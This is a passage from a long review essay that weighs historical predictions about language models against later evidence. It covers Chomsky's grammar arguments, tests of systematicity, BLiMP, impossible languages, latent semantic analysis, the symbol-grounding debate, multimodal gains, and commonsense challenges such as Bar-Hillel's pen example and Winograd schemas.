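After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, a difference in log loss of 17.6 bits. Norvig repeated the test using a cruder model with no classes and very simple smoothing. He trained it on books from 1800 to 1954, so Chomsky's sentence could not have appeared in the data, and the grammatical string was still about 10,000 times as probable.

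Chomsky's claim about "any statistical model" is therefore false even of models that look back only one word. But his pair of sentences was an easy test. Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin (2013), in *Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality*, trained a model that used word classes and the previous two words on about 13 million words of British text. It could tell ordinary sentences from their reversals with 98.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.1% when the ungrammatical version only swapped two nearby words. Guessing would have scored 50%.

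*Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) compared two probabilistic models, a trigram model and a recurrent network, with existing grammatical theories, using sentences from journal articles, a textbook and Chomsky's example. The models explained 13% to 31% of the gradience in people's judgements, meaning how much better people find some sentences than others. But they lost 43% to 49% of the coverage in sorting sentences into acceptable and unacceptable, and 12% to 35% on phenomena that linguists had established by experiment. A model can thus pass Chomsky's test and still be a poor grammar of English. Because the study tested only these two models, the results are only weak evidence about the limits of larger predictors.

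### Agreement at a distance

Chomsky (1956) proved in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that a machine with finite memory cannot capture English grammar. A finite-state machine moves between a fixed number of internal states and produces a word at each move. An n-gram model is one example, with the last few words as its state. In English, some words require a partner later in the sentence, as "if" requires "then" and "either" requires "or". A whole sentence can come between the two, and that sentence can contain a pair of its own, as in "If either the dog barks or the baby cries, then we leave". Partway through such a sentence, the machine's state must record which pairs are open and in what order. With two kinds of pair and m of them open, that takes at least 2^m states, so ten open pairs require 1,024 states and thirty require more than a billion. English grammar sets no limit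 on the nesting, so no finite number of states is enough.

The proof is correct, and Norvig accepts it. He gives the example "She never, ever, ever, ever … fiddles around", in which "fiddles" must agree with "She" no matter how many times "ever" comes between them. He replies that the flaw is limited to one family of models and is not shared by probabilistic models in general, since probabilistic grammars that build trees do not have it.

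Strictly speaking, GPT-2 is a finite-state model. It looks back at most 1,024 tokens and chooses from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it can be in only about 10^4,814 different situations. But this would matter only for a sentence whose words depend on each other across more than 1,024 tokens. Chomsky considered a limit of this kind and replied that a finite-state grammar would then be possible but too complex to be of use, since such a grammar would be little better than a list. This is true of a grammar that writes out every state separately, but GPT-2 uses the same 1.5 billion parameters in every situation.

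Chomsky made a worse misjudgement in a footnote to *Syntactic Structures*. He considered a device that produces sentences from left to right, like a finite-state machine, but has more capacity. He saw so many difficulties that he wrote that it "seems pointless to pursue this approach any further". For practical purposes, recurrent networks and transformers are devices of this kind.

### The probability of a sentence

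In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one, under any known interpretation". Norvig takes this to be the old argument that a new sentence must have a probability of zero. The passage Quine quotes in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) contains another premise. Chomsky says there that the probability of his producing a given English sentence is empirically indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one, because both are so close to zero.

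The philosopher Quine, whose account of language Chomsky was attacking, replied that Chomsky had left out the circumstances. He argued that solubility would be a useless concept if it meant the chance of dissolving without specifying that the substance is in water. Language models address this objection directly by giving each word a probability that depends on the words before it. After a page of English, a good model gives a sensible English sentence a far higher probability than a Japanese one.

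Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, reads Chomsky more charitably, as attacking a theory in which people learn only the sentences they have met. On this reading, his point was that any account of learning must explain how people generalise from limited evidence. Hao concludes that Chomsky and the statisticians agree, since every language model generalises in some way. Chomsky may well have meant this, but it turns an objection to probability into a requirement that probabilistic models can meet. As he worded it, the claim was already wrong in 1969, because Shannon had given the probability of a sentence a usable interpretation in 1948. Developers pre-train every GPT model by raising the probability it gives to the sentences in its training text.

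### Applying a rule to a new word

Other sceptics doubted neural networks rather than probability. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They attributed this property, which they called systematicity, to the mind combining symbols according to rules, so that the parts of one thought can be reused in the other. They argued that nothing in the design of a neural network ensures that a network that learns one sentence will understand the other. A network might happen to be systematic, but that would not explain why people always are.

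In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus describes training a simple network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1, because that part of the network had learned to produce only 0. People who see the same examples usually infer the rule "repeat whatever you are given". Marcus concluded that a model of the mind needs operations on variables, which apply to any item.

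In late 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of some 20,000 commands, and the networks got more than 99% of the rest right. The researchers then kept "jump" out of every longer command in training, while including other verbs in all their combinations. The best network carried out only about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with something else. Networks trained only on short action sequences also did badly on longer ones. Lake and Baroni noted that a person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

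These results were sound, but the networks had been trained only on SCAN. A language model is trained on thousands of verbs in thousands of combinations, and GPT-3 could use a made-up word after one definition. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a model from the GPT-3 family on SCAN with 14 worked examples in the prompt. When the prompt had it break each command into parts and solve them in order, it got at least 99% right, even on sequences longer than those in the examples. With an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, it got 16%. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn described, a system that can behave systematically but does not do so reliably.

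Lake and Baroni themselves reported a more direct remedy in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and in each one it had to work out the meanings of new words from a few examples. It then combined new words about as well as people did and passed the "jump" test, but it still failed on sequences longer than those in its training. The transformer's design also helps with Marcus's problem, because attention can copy an earlier token whatever that token is.

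Marcus, like Lake and Baroni, was right that ordinary networks learn rules less reliably than people when the training examples leave gaps. Their view is wrong if it means that networks cannot apply rules to new items. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by applying rules correctly over many steps to unfamiliar problems. Those systems were also trained by reinforcement learning, so their success is only partly due to prediction.

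### How well GPT-2 learned English grammar

BLiMP, the test of paired sentences that the BabyLM contest uses, is the broadest early check on what GPT-2 had learned from prediction alone. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated its 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs from templates that linguists had written. None of the models was trained for the task.

| Area of grammar | Example, with the unacceptable form in brackets | 5-gram model | Recurrent network | GPT-2 | Individual people |
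|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves (herself) | 48% | 92% | 99.6% | 98% |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust (disgusts) Kayla | 60% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than (at most) six guys | 54% | 65% | 71% | 87% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? (Which is John fixing bikes?) | 57% | 47% | 71% | 85% |
| All 12 areas | | 61% | 70% | 82% | 89% |

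The 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four words, did little better than guessing, as Chomsky's argument about short memory would suggest. GPT-2 was close to people on agreement but well behind them on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. The human figures are for individuals; when 20 people judged each pair, the majority agreed with the linguists on 96.4% of pairs. Researchers have since built similar tests for other languages, including one that covers subject agreement in 101 languages, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026).

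Some linguists object that people can judge a sentence on its own, without a partner to compare it with. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a model needs the partner. They suppose that a writer first has a message m and then expresses it either grammatically or with a mistake, which g records:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over messages and both values of g

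A sentence can therefore be improbable because its grammar is bad or because people seldom have reason to say it. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people on Earth rarely write about several moons. If a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence express the same message, the probability of that message, P(m), affects both equally, so the difference between their probabilities comes mostly from the grammatical mistake.

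Hu and colleagues then pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without pairing them. Given one of each at random, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 score the grammatical one higher at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% right on matched pairs. Chomsky predicted in 1957 that if word sequences were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. He was right about that, but wrong to see no relation between the ranking and grammar.

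Statistics may still reveal grammar despite this overlap. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) draws a parallel with physics, where a sword falling out of the sky is extremely improbable but breaks no physical law. By Chomsky's reasoning, nobody could use statistics about observed events to discover the laws of physics.

Chomsky was therefore right that n-gram models can't learn grammar, but wrong about statistical models in general. GPT-2 learned most of the contrasts in the test from text alone by predicting from left to right, the approach he had dismissed. He had hedged in 1957, though, writing that a more elaborate link between statistics and syntax was not "unthinkable" but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

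### Impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, made a different argument in a *New York Times* essay. They wrote that programs such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that children learn human languages easily but would not learn a language with, for example, a rule that depends on counting words. If a network learns both kinds of language equally well, its success with English is little evidence of how children learn it.

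Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and one put the verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned the altered languages less well than English, and the gap was largest for random shuffling.

Random shuffling is weak evidence, however, because it makes text harder for any predictor. Ten different words have 3.6 million possible orders, so choosing one at random can add up to 21.8 bits that nobody could predict. Reversing a text adds no such randomness because it can be undone, so an ideal predictor would have the same total log loss in either direction. Only changes that a learner could undo show which patterns it is biased toward, and studies of such changes have produced conflicting results.

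*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the literature and concludes that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the impossible languages they find hard to learn are simply more complex or random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends the test to other languages, again with GPT-2. Each language's learning curve resembled those of its impossible variants, and no stable boundary separated possible languages from impossible ones.

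*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the opposite result. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 0.83 on natural English, 1.63 on a version with a counting rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed English. But each language had only one training run. If the losses are in nats per token, as is usual, 0.83 is unusually low for a small model, so the text was probably very repetitive or the model had partly memorised it.

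The evidence about humans is also thin. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. The main evidence is that people's language areas become less active when they process impossible structures. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, the contrast linguists care about most. On present evidence, GPT-2 has at most a weak preference for humanlike languages. That counts against it as a model of how children learn language, but it has still learned English, even if it could also learn languages no child would.

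### Whether the models explain anything

Linguists disagree more about what to conclude from language models than about what the models can do. After ChatGPT's release, Steven Piantadosi declared that "the success of large language models is a failure for generative theories", meaning theories in Chomsky's tradition. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied in 2023 that a scientific theory has to explain, which these models largely fail to do (both quoted in Hao). *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the models cannot meaningfully inform the study of human language.

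Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position in 2025, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends it against commentators from both sides. On this view, language models provide evidence about language and force linguists to rethink some approaches, but they do not replace linguistic theories. The view also holds that anyone who wants to understand how a model handles language will need the concepts of linguistic theory or have to reinvent them.

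This evidence bears most directly on the claim that children learn some grammatical rules from too few examples, and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. If a network learns such a rule from a similar amount of text, the text contained enough evidence for it, at least for that learner. Hao gives two reasons for caution. Networks also start with built-in tendencies. And ranking a good sentence above a bad one only requires treating the bad one as less likely, while a child must also learn that some sentences are ungrammatical.

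Chomsky's view of explanation hardly changed. In a 2010 lecture he said nobody would study how bees communicate by filming swarms and predicting statistically what they would do next. *Straw men and Bee Science* (2011), a post on the blog Language Log, replies that bee researchers collected very detailed observations, including a 25-day record of a single bee, and were held back by having too few observations. Norvig argues that people can learn from a model with billions of parameters by studying where it succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with data.

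Chomsky claimed in 1957 that models built on probability offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions about syntax. This was fair to the models of the time and is still partly right. GPT-2's preference for "The cats annoy Tim" over "The cats annoys Tim" does not explain what agreement is or why so many languages have it. But Chomsky also saw explaining how people come to know a grammar from limited experience as a basic problem, and linguists of every school now argue over the evidence that trained predictors provide on that question.

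## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A program could learn that "The cats annoy Tim" is better English than "The cats annoys Tim" and still know nothing about cats. Whether a learner can work out what words mean from text alone is a separate dispute, and Chomsky's arguments about grammar do little to settle it.

### The company a word keeps

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more they differ in the sentences where they occur. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same sentences, while "lawyer" appears in many where "oculist" would be strange. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the line that became the idea's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." ACL Wiki's *Distributional Hypothesis* describes the idea as the basis of statistical semantics. The view that a learner can get a word's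 meaning from its contexts is now usually called distributional semantics.

Supporters of the approach disagreed about how much of meaning it could capture. Sahlgren (2008) argued that, on the approach's own assumptions, its representations are "full-blown accounts of linguistic meaning". The approach assumes that a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. Anyone who thinks that "rabbit" gets part of its meaning from rabbits will reject that assumption, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a sceptic.

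### Latent semantic analysis

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) turned the distributional idea into a model of how people learn words. Thomas Landauer had earlier estimated the capacity of human memory, and Susan Dumais worked on document search. The model uses a five-step method that engineers first developed for document search.

1. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage, and enter how often the word occurs in the passage. Landauer and Dumais used 4.6 million words from a students' encyclopedia, which gave 60,768 rows and 30,473 columns.
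2. Weight the entries. Each count n becomes ln(1 + n), so that repeating a word in the same passage adds less and less. Then divide by the word's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in each passage. A word like "the" occurs nearly everywhere, so its entropy is high and it counts for little.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra that rewrites the table as a sum of patterns and gives the strength of each.
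4. Keep only the strongest few hundred patterns. Each word is now a list of, say, 300 numbers.
5. Compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.

A table of five words and three passages is small enough to work through by hand. The counts are invented, and the weighting is left out.

| Word | A | B | C | A, rebuilt | B, rebuilt | C, rebuilt |
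|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| physician | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chord | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition finds three patterns across the passages: (1, 1, 0) with strength 1.73, (0, 0, 1) with strength 1.41, and (1, −1, 0) with strength 1. The row for "doctor" is half the first pattern plus half the third, and the row for "physician" is half the first minus half the third. Keeping only the two strongest patterns removes the third, so both rows become (½, ½, 0). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 1 because both words occur with "hospital", although they never occur together. "Guitar" remains unrelated to both.

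Landauer and Dumais use a story about three houses to explain why throwing information away can help. Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then mentions that all three stand on one straight road. His estimates can't all be right, and about 4.5, 4.5 and 9 is a better guess. Word counts are similarly noisy, and fitting them all into fewer dimensions uses each count to help correct the others.

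The same thing happens with real text. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) analyzes the titles of nine technical memos, five about computer interfaces and four about the mathematics of graphs. "Human" and "user" never share a title, and their rows in the table of word counts have a correlation of −0.38. Reducing the table to two dimensions raises the correlation to 0.94. The rebuilt table also gives "trees" a count of 0.66 in a title that contains "graph" and "minors" but not "trees". Estimating counts this way is a kind of text prediction, although it ignores word order.

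### The synonym test and Plato's problem

Landauer and Dumais tested the method on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question asks which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word, and the program picked the one with the highest cosine to the given word. It got 64.4% right. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5% on the same questions. Random guessing would average 25%, so the figures below use a standard correction that sets that score to zero.

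| Method | Score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| Pick the word that shares most passages with the question word | 11% |
| Two or three dimensions | 13% |
| The full weighted table, with no reduction | 16% |
| About 300 dimensions | 53% |
| Foreign applicants | 53% |

The tie with the applicants is partly luck, because the researchers chose 300 dimensions by seeing which number did best on this test. Scores for nearby numbers of dimensions ranged from 45% to 53%. The large gain from reducing the number of dimensions doesn't depend on that choice.

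The program wrongly rated "nurse" as slightly more similar to "physician" than "doctor" was, and it put "verbally" very close to "sadomasochism", which nobody could explain. In a sample of word pairs from a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, the antonyms had cosines as high as the synonyms, about 0.18 for both. So the method is good at finding words that belong to the same subject but bad at telling synonyms from antonyms.

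"Plato's problem" is the puzzle of how people come to know more than their experience seems to have taught them. Chomsky used it to argue for inborn knowledge of language. Vocabulary growth is one example. An American seventh grader reads about 50 paragraphs a day and learns 10 to 15 words a day, mostly by reading. Yet in experiments, children learn about one new word for every 20 paragraphs they read. At that rate, they would learn only 2.5 words a day.

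Landauer and Dumais used a simulation to look for vocabulary growth that reading experiments had not detected. They replaced test words with nonsense words in a controlled number of passages, varied the amount of other text, and fitted a curve to the results. Scaled to a schoolchild's reading, the curve implies that each paragraph adds about 0.05 words to a vocabulary through the words in it and 0.15 through words that are not in it. At 50 paragraphs a day, that makes ten words a day. Reading about nurses and wards, for instance, would slightly shift the position of "physician" in the model even if the word never appeared. If children learn in a similar way, experiments that test only the words on the page miss three quarters of the gain.

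"A Solution to Plato's Problem" concludes that its method solves the problem "for at least one case, that of learning word similarities from text". That claim is reasonable and narrower than the title, but the estimate of ten words learned a day extrapolates to all of English from a curve based on 80 questions. It also counts a word as partly learned whenever the odds of a right answer rise a little.

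Two later results strengthened the case. In the mid-2000s Peter Turney, of Canada's National Research Council, applied singular value decomposition to counts of the phrases that join pairs of words in a large collection of text. His program got 56% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, where the average applicant got 57%. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which used prediction instead of counting. A small network learned to guess a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and this training produced a list of numbers for each word. Learning what words mean had become almost the same task as learning to predict text. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a list close to that for "queen", once the three starting words were excluded.

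### Symbols defined only by symbols

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no success of this kind could amount to understanding. In his thought experiment, Searle sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one batch with another. By following the rules, he produces answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running such a program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing "the man does not have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

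Searle grants that the answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't rule out any level of performance by a machine, and GPT-4's performance isn't evidence for or against it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 version has more to do with learning. Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and his solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. Grounding now means a link between words and the perception or action they refer to. Harnad did not think every word needed such a link, because someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes".

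Landauer and Dumais agreed with proponents of grounding that words must be connected to reality at least occasionally, but thought that only a small portion of words, and few of the encounters with them, need involve direct experience. The two sides differed over how small that portion could be, and neither could test what happens when it is zero. That test became possible later with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained only on text.

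Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated Harnad's problem for language models in 2020, too late to count as a forecast. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and something outside language. In their illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages and impersonates one of them. It fails when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Current language models routinely handle requests like that, so the practical part of the argument has failed, but their success does not show that the definition of meaning is wrong.

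Xie and Alanwar (2026) review the replies in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*. In one, Anders Søgaard argues that the relations among words are similar across languages and resemble the relations among images, so a learner could work out much of what words refer to by matching the two structures. William Merrill and colleagues partly supported Bender and Koller with a formal result. A learner can recover meanings from true statements if each expression always has the same value, but the task can be impossible for any program if values change with context, as with "here" or "it". That impossibility is a worst case, and ordinary text has many clues about what "it" refers to.

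### Grounding in other sentences

Some writers took a position between these camps well before language models could test it. In the paper that answered Chomsky's example about green ideas, Pereira said most computational work had a fundamental weakness because it treated language as cut off from the world. People learn language in a "rich perceptual and motor environment", which he thought probably gave them crucial clues. But building such an environment into a program was enormously difficult, so he suggested a "weaker form of grounding" in linguistic context. When "stocks", "bonds" and "bank" occur together, for example, "bank" probably doesn't mean a riverbank. Sentences are evidence for other sentences, and a program's grasp of them can be measured by whether it identifies when one follows from another or when an answer fits a question.

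Pereira was right about how models could learn from text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from text to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers tested them largely on these tasks. He made no claim about how much models could learn from the weaker grounding.

Mahoney made a bolder case for text in 2009, arguing that any knowledge that can be tested in words can also be learned in words. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person who has been told so can say what colour it is just as well. He accepted that swimming and recognising a face or a new smell can't be learned from words, but thought nobody could devise a verbal test for them.

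Taken literally, this is close to a truism, since anyone who can write down the right answers could also have put them in the training text. But existing text may not contain them. Mahoney noted that Google returned more hits for "the sky is blue" than for "the sky is green", though people often don't write down what everyone can see. Evidence from real blind people offers partial support. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind agree with sighted people about most aspects of how animals look, and differ most on colour.

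Landauer and colleagues claimed less for text, admitting that a model without senses, feelings or a body would have a "somewhat sterile and bloodless" picture of reality. They wrote that its knowledge of the world would at best be like a well-read nun's knowledge of sex, which people have often thought sufficient for advising the young.

### Colour, space and the body in text-only models

Text turned out to contain a good deal of information about what things look like. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only language models represent colour words with a standard colour space, in which distances match how different two colours look to people. The two were similar, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 prompts that paired words such as "left" with positions in small grids written out as text. The largest version could often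 apply the words to new grids, and even to directions missing from the examples. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* reports "surprisingly" human-like answers from models in repeats of three experiments on spatial language.

Such results show structure, which is easier to acquire than the ability to use it reliably. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 questions. The BabyLM contest's small models had done little better than guessing on this test. Each sentence in it is sensible in one situation and wrong in another, so knowing which sentences are common doesn't help. All 20 models did worse than people. They were best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. They also tended to do better on questions that were easier for a simple word2vec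 comparison, while people's scores hardly depended on this.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of human and machine concepts, and it separates the kinds of knowledge more finely. It uses about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales cover qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five cover movements of parts of the body. "Flower", for instance, is rated for smell and for use of the torso. The researchers put the same questions to four models and tested whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another.

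| Model | Training data | Other scales matched, of 7 | Sensory scales matched, of 6 | Motor scales matched, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, matched people on none of the 11 scales for the senses and the body. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that such knowledge depends more on having a body. Both could be true. But these are early models, and the study did not include a later text-only one such as DeepSeek-V3, so the results don't show the limit of what a model can learn from text.

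The claim that meaning can be learned from text alone was broadly right if it means that a learner can pick up enough from words alone to use them well. Landauer and Dumais deserve the most credit because they explained how this would work. They proposed that most of what a reader learns about a word comes indirectly, from text about other things. They were partly wrong about the mechanism, since their method discarded word order, which every successful language model depends on. Training on 4.6 million words was enough for their method to handle a synonym test, but GPT-3 was trained on over 40,000 times as much text. Mahoney was right that a machine could answer a vast range of questions about a world it had never seen, but too optimistic in suggesting that nothing testable in words would be hard to learn from them.

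The claim that grounding is necessary predicted competence poorly. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks and Llama 3.1 did well in a Turing test, though both had learned only from text. The claim holds up better for knowledge of how things smell or what it takes to pick them up. If it is about understanding in Searle's sense, a test of performance can't settle it.

### What images change

Landauer and Dumais described multimodal training in outline in 1997. They wrote that if someone added pictures of scenes with and without rabbits as extra columns in the table, and filled in a few cells in the rows for "rabbit" and "hare", the method could easily learn which pictures go with the words. They admitted that finding the rabbit in the picture was a separate problem. Developers now usually have a network cut an image into patches and turn each into a list of numbers that the language model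 can treat like a token. The model then learns to predict text that accompanies the image. The 1997 proposal was a good forecast of the kind of data that would link words to what they describe.

It is harder to establish how much images help, because developers change many things between one model and the next. Xu and colleagues ranked the 18 scales by how closely each is related to vision in people's ratings. The scales closest to vision gained most from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains. From PaLM to Gemini, it accounted for 26%. These results are what one would expect if images were responsible for the gains.

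Taste doesn't fit this explanation. People's ratings for taste are almost uncorrelated (0.01) with their ratings for vision. Yet GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, and GPT-4 almost closed that gap. GPT-4 can hardly have learned what things taste of from pictures. At least some of the improvement must have come from its greater size, additional text or post-training, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had not learned everything about the senses that can be learned from text.

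Images made a modest difference on exams. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with vision and 157 without it on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. Its bar exam score was the same with and without vision. Most of the knowledge these exams test is available in text, as Mahoney's argument would suggest.

Training on images also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the images it is given. Xie and Alanwar gave six models conflicting images and text. As one source became less reliable, the models relied more on the other, but their shift was only 11% to 82% as large as an ideal observer's, and many answers copied the text.

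For Harnad, a camera feeding a learned network is at least the right kind of connection, though a still picture gives a much more limited one than a body that can move and touch things. Searle would not have accepted it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot, and he replied that signals from a television camera would only give the man in the room more symbols to manipulate. On his view, adding images could never settle whether the machine understands, however much they improved its answers.

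## Commonsense knowledge that people do not write down

Searle was willing to suppose that a machine gave perfect answers, but other sceptics doubted that a machine would get that far. Their reason was that many ordinary questions depend on knowledge so obvious that people hardly ever state it, so a program that learned only from text would have very little to learn it from.

### "The box was in the pen"

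In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the argument with a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The box is in the pen, and he is happy. A reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

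Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. Nothing in the story gives the size of a pen, so a machine could take in the whole book without learning it. When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia". He called this idea "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

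Bar-Hillel was right that the surrounding words are not always enough to interpret a word. GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 earlier tokens as context, much as Weaver imagined, but it also needs to know the sizes of pens and boxes. GPT models learn these in pre-training from sentences people have written about pens and boxes, whereas Bar-Hillel thought somebody would have to supply an encyclopedia. He was therefore wrong that no "imaginable" program could interpret his example sentence correctly. His milder forecast, that fully automatic high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, held for about half a century. His example is now a poor test because people have quoted it for more than sixty years, so models may have seen it in training.

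### Entering common sense by hand

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to build something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. For Douglas Lenat's project, Cyc, they planned to spend a decade entering facts and common sense into a database by hand. The common sense would be "the sort of knowledge that an encyclopedia would assume the reader knew", such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

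The expert systems of the day, which stored specialists' rules, often did well within their field but failed on anything their builders had not foreseen. Lenat and colleagues blamed a lack of general knowledge. They had considered getting this knowledge through machine learning or programs that understand language, but thought decades of work had shown that these approaches do not scale up without a large starting base of knowledge. People learn something new by noting how it differs from something similar they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing has little to compare new material with.

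Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots. The frame for irrigation has slots for the recipient (plants) and what irrigation helps them do (grow). The frame for teaching has the same slots, filled with students and learning, so the program can detect that the two are somewhat alike. Someone adding a new frame could copy a similar one and edit it. Lenat and colleagues expected this to get easier as the database grew, because there would more often be a close match to copy.

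### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, wanted a test that a program could not pass without common sense. His Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2010–11, is named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In Levesque's best-known schema, the program must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", the answer is the suitcase.

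The two versions of a Winograd schema have different answers but differ by only a word or phrase, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes further rules meant to prevent shortcuts. A schema could not say that women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. Nor could it ask whether a racecar or a school bus was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 95%.

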